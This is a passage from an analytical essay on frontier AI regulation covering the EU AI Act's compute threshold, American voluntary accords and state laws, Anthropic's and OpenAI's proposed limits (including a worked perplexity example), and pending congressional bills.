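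Thresholds only partly solve this dilemma. A government can agree on a rule now and apply it when the evidence shows that a threshold has been crossed. But if the evidence is ambiguous at that point, as it was in Anthropic's biology tests, officials face the same dilemma again, with less time to resolve it.

The European Union avoids some of the ambiguity by using a cruder measure. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company can estimate this number before it trains a model, but the number is a poor guide to danger, as DeepSeek's model, trained with relatively little computing, suggested. Developers of models above the threshold must assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes, withdraw a model from the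 market and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are too new to have much of a record.

American federal policy still relies on promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors but is not enforceable in court. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire the auditors. State law is firmer, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*). New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

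Such laws grew partly out of the companies' own frameworks, which makes them practical. But where a law lets each developer set its own thresholds, the developer also decides how much risk the public should bear, so the given-goals claim fails.

*Governing Hyperobjects* makes a more radical objection, that AI is too large and scattered for regulation to work. It argues that regulators need an object with clear limits and an identifiable owner, and that AI, like global warming, has neither. The article recommends building rules into the software itself, but concedes that a regulator can treat any particular model as an ordinary object. Frontier rules do this, and only a few companies train frontier models, so the objection has more force against attempts to govern AI after people have copied and adapted it widely.

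### Proposals to limit the pace

On 30 November Amodei proposed five rules for federal law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists them as risk assessments that cover training and internal use, compulsory tests by the government or licensed bodies, evaluators with the same access as employees, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to improve later ones, and a power to block a model whose safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that a company that blames its competitors for its own retreat should push harder for regulation, and this proposal partly answers their criticism.

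A few hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed a shared limit on capabilities, which companies would exceed only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. They want to base it mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of words and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If a model gives the next two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

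Perplexity remains useful after a model has solved every problem in a hacking test, and a company can track it throughout training. But it does not measure any particular danger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki admits the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures, and the company has not settled who would enforce the limit. OpenAI says society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but this leaves the choice of measure to experts.

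By early December Congress had three serious bills that would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest, because it would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The bill had only one Republican sponsor. It would let the Commerce Secretary order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, that length would grow about 23-fold over those 18 months.
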